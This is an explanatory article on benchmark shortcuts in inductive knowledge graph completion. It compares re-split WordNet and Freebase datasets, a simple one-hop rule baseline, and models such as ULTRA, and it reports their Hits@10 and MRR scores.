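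Part of the jump on Freebase probably has another cause. PageRank usually ranks an entity's direct neighbors highest, but the last cleaning step of FB15k-237 ensured that no direct neighbor is ever a correct answer, so 2.7% is an unusually low starting point. The inductive splits draw new test triples at random, which can bring directly linked pairs back into the test. Shomer and colleagues' figures for the largest Freebase split do include test pairs one step apart.

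Changing the settings for the cut didn't solve the problem. Across 17 combinations of settings on FB15k-237, with three random cuts for each, the lowest average Hits@10 for PageRank was 16.6%, and the combination that produced it left only about 7,600 triples for training.

### Cutting where the graph is thin

To fix this, they divide the graph with a clustering algorithm that looks for groups of entities with many links inside the group and few to the outside. One group becomes the training graph and one or two others become target graphs. Because few routes ran between the groups, separating them changes distances within each group much less. They chose groups whose distances resembled those in the original graph.

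| | WN18RR: PageRank Hits@10 | WN18RR: distance gap | FB15k-237: PageRank Hits@10 | FB15k-237: distance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 46.2% | 4.1 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| Old inductive splits | 66.0% | 6.3 | 21.4% | 2.42 |
| New inductive splits | 45.1% | 3.2 | 10.8% | 0.48 |

The Freebase columns cover splits with new relations as well as new entities. On the new splits, the distance gap is back to its original size, but PageRank still scores four times as high as on FB15k-237. This is consistent with the redrawn test triples accounting for some of the increase.

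Shomer and colleagues then trained five inductive models on the new splits. These are their average Hits@10 scores:

| Model | WordNet, old | WordNet, new | Freebase, old | Freebase, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 72.2% | 52.5% | 24.8% | 26.9% |
| RED-GNN | 70.6% | 50.3% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Neural LP | 67.6% | 26.4% | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| InGram | 49.9% | 23.0% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| NodePiece | 29.8% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 3.9% |

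They conclude that removing the shortcut makes the benchmarks harder. The WordNet scores, averaged over two target graphs, fell for every model, but the two graphs differ greatly in difficulty. On the first, PageRank scores 66.2% and NBFNet 75.5%, so it is as easy as the old splits. On the second, they score 24.0% and 29.4%. On Freebase, however, three of the five models improved, and InGram, which was designed for unseen relations, fell from first place to third.

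### Few answers left

The cut also changes which answers are common. *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the relation "profession" in FB15k-237 and its four inductive splits. The last column gives the MRR of a popularity baseline on questions about a person's profession.

| Graph | Most common professions, with their share of profession triples | MRR |
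|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | actor 20.7%, screenwriter 7.9%, film producer 7.8% | .432 |
| v1 | singer-songwriter 38.4%, comedian 35.9%, journalist 8.9% | .583 |
| v2 | musician 35.0%, writer 27.1%, record producer 20.3% | .482 |
| v3 | actor 66.2%, film director 18.1%, comedian 7.7% | .848 |
| v4 | film producer 36.9%, film director 27.4%, comedian 12.6% | .669 |

In a graph cut this way, "actor" is an entity like any other, so it can be in the training graph or the target graph but not both. Only a few professions end up in each target graph. If a person's profession is not in the same graph as the person, the triple linking them is dropped, and the few professions that remain account for all the profession triples left.

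The percentages fit this explanation closely. In FB15k-237, actor, film director and comedian together make up 28.7% of the profession triples, and actor accounts for 72% of those. In v3 the three make up 92.0%, and actor's share of them is still 72%. The cut kept the professions' relative popularity but removed most of the competing professions. Filtered ranking also helps, because it removes a person's other listed professions from the candidates.

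Profession is an extreme case, however. According to a supplementary page hosted by the University of Mannheim, the popularity rule alone has an MRR of .19 to .22 over all queries on the four Freebase splits. This is no better than the .235 achieved by predicting common answers on FB15k-237, although the two methods differ in detail. On the smallest NELL split, the rule's MRR, Hits@1 and Hits@10 are all exactly .5, which suggests that all 100 test queries in one direction have the same answer.

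### A baseline that looks one link away

Meilicke and colleagues combined popularity with three other kinds of simple rule. They ran AnyBURL on the target graph and restricted it to the four patterns below and their versions with head and tail swapped. The examples come from the v3 split.

| Pattern | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is common for the relation | A person's profession is actor | 66.2% |
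| The entity has some link of another kind | Someone who made a film is a film director by profession | 33.3% |
| The entity has a link to one particular entity | Someone who won an award for visual effects worked as a makeup artist | 26.3% |
| The two entities already share a link | If Y is a friend of X, X is a friend of Y | 66.6% |

The baseline computes each rule's confidence from the visible triples of the target graph. For the first pattern, it counts the relation's triples, so the confidence is the share of them that contain the answer. For the second and third, it counts entities. If 19 people in the graph had won the visual-effects award and five of them had worked as makeup artists, the third rule would have a confidence of 5/19, or 26.3%. For the last pattern, it counts pairs of entities.

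As usual in AnyBURL, a candidate gets the score of its highest-scoring rule. Suppose the query is for the profession of Ann, who has made a film. "Actor" scores .662 from the first rule. "Film director" scores .333, because the rule about making a film scores higher than its general share of .181. "Comedian" scores .077. The baseline ranks them in that order, but if the graph already lists Ann as an actor, the filter removes "actor" and "film director" comes first.

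The baseline never uses the training graph, so none of its score can come from knowledge transferred between graphs. None of its rules combines two triples, and it took less than six minutes per split on an ordinary laptop. It counts triples in the target graph, but every inductive model also uses that graph to make predictions.

### Results on 27 splits

The main comparison is with ULTRA. In *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained it on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-M and then applied it to other graphs without further training. ULTRA first builds a second graph whose nodes are relations. It links two relations if they share an entity in one of four ways, for instance if the same entity is the tail of "authored" and the head of "genre". These four kinds of link exist in any knowledge graph, so the same 177,000-parameter network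 can run on relations that were not in its training data.

The table averages the published MRRs within each family of splits. "Best earlier model" means the best score for each split before ULTRA.

| Family | Splits | One-hop baseline | ULTRA | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 4 | .559 | .575 | .640 |
| Freebase | 4 | .487 | .497 | .477 |
| NELL | 4 | .636 | .576 | .464 |
| ILPC (Wikidata) | 2 | .286 | .296 | .100 |
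| Freebase, new relations | 4 | .362 | .395 | .166 |
| Wikidata, new relations | 4 | .251 | .253 | .152 |
| NELL, new relations | 5 | .366 | .397 | .291 |
| All | 27 | .429 | .435 | .342 |

The baseline beat the best earlier model on 23 of the 27 splits, all except the four from WordNet. ULTRA led the earlier models by .093 on average, and the baseline reproduced .086 of that lead. The baseline also had the highest score on six splits, even when the comparison included a version of ULTRA with extra training on each benchmark. Five of those six come from NELL, which Shomer and colleagues left out of their study because earlier work had found most of its triples too generic or meaningless.

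The rules that matter differ between dataset families. On WordNet, popularity alone has an MRR of .007 to .063, so nearly all of the baseline's .559 must come from the other patterns, mostly from copying reversed links. Copying works because test links leak through symmetric relations, a flaw that WN18RR inherited from WN18 and passed on to the inductive splits.

Newer models have not moved far from this baseline. Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, turned every fact into a node linked to its head, tail and relation, so that an ordinary graph neural network could read any knowledge graph. Pradel trained one for 30 minutes on a single graph of 4,245 triples. The table compares average MRR on the 25 splits that these studies share:

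| Method | Trained on | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| TRIX, a successor to ULTRA (published) | three datasets | .462 |
| ULTRA (published) | three datasets | .447 |
| One-hop baseline | nothing beyond the target graph | .440 |
| Pradel's network | one small graph | .434 |
| ULTRA (re-run by Pradel) | three datasets | .430 |

Changing only the software shifts ULTRA's score by .017, enough to change whether it ranks above or below the baseline. Pradel also found a fault in FBNELL, a split outside these 25. FBNELL's target graph has five entities with no visible triples, and Pradel's 15 main models ranked those five above the correct answer for nearly every query. The best of these models had an MRR of .106 on FBNELL, against .473 for ULTRA.

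### Does ULTRA transfer anything?

A high score on these benchmarks doesn't prove that a model has transferred knowledge about relations from one graph to another, since a method that transfers nothing scores about the same. But the comparison doesn't show that ULTRA transfers nothing, because two methods with the same average can succeed on different queries. ULTRA's parameters also come entirely from other graphs, so its success on a new one must reflect something it learned elsewhere. This may be reasoning over several links, or a general skill at spotting common answers and copying existing links. Meilicke and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ULTRA and their baseline both exploit the skew in the target graph. Scoring the models only on queries that the one-hop rules get wrong would help to separate these possibilities.

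ULTRA did very well on the splits made by clustering. With new relations on Freebase, its Hits@10 was 69.6% and 64.5% on the two target graphs, compared with 27.5% and 33.3% for the best model trained in the usual way. Shomer and colleagues took this as a sign that ULTRA generalizes much better to unseen relations. But the one-hop baseline has 64.4% and 59.6% on the same graphs, according to the University of Mannheim page, so most of ULTRA's advantage is available without any transfer. Over seven of the new target graphs, ULTRA leads the baseline on six, by one to five percentage points, and trails on the seventh by four. The page concludes that the new splits are not significantly more challenging. Clustering corrected the distances but not always the skew. On one of the CoDEx-M graphs, popularity alone has an MRR of .359, compared with .135 for a popularity baseline on all of CoDEx-M.

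ULTRA's small lead could also have come from leakage, since it was trained on the datasets that many of the splits were taken from. Shomer and colleagues checked this by retraining the model without the parent dataset of each new split. Hits@10 fell by less than five percentage points on every split and barely changed on WordNet, so memorized test triples explain little of ULTRA's score.

Meilicke and colleagues want researchers to reconsider the requirement that the training and test graphs share no entities. The usual justification for inductive models is that graphs grow, but a new product normally joins an existing category, and a new protein interacts with known ones. A test that added new entities to the training graph would be closer to this use and would not require deleting most of the professions.

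Researchers have continued to use the old splits. *KGPFN* (2026), which appeared two months before Meilicke and colleagues presented their baseline at a July conference, treats its results on these splits as evidence that its model transfers to graphs with unseen entities and relations. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026), from October, evaluates a new model on the same collection of 54 graphs and takes the competing models' scores from their papers.
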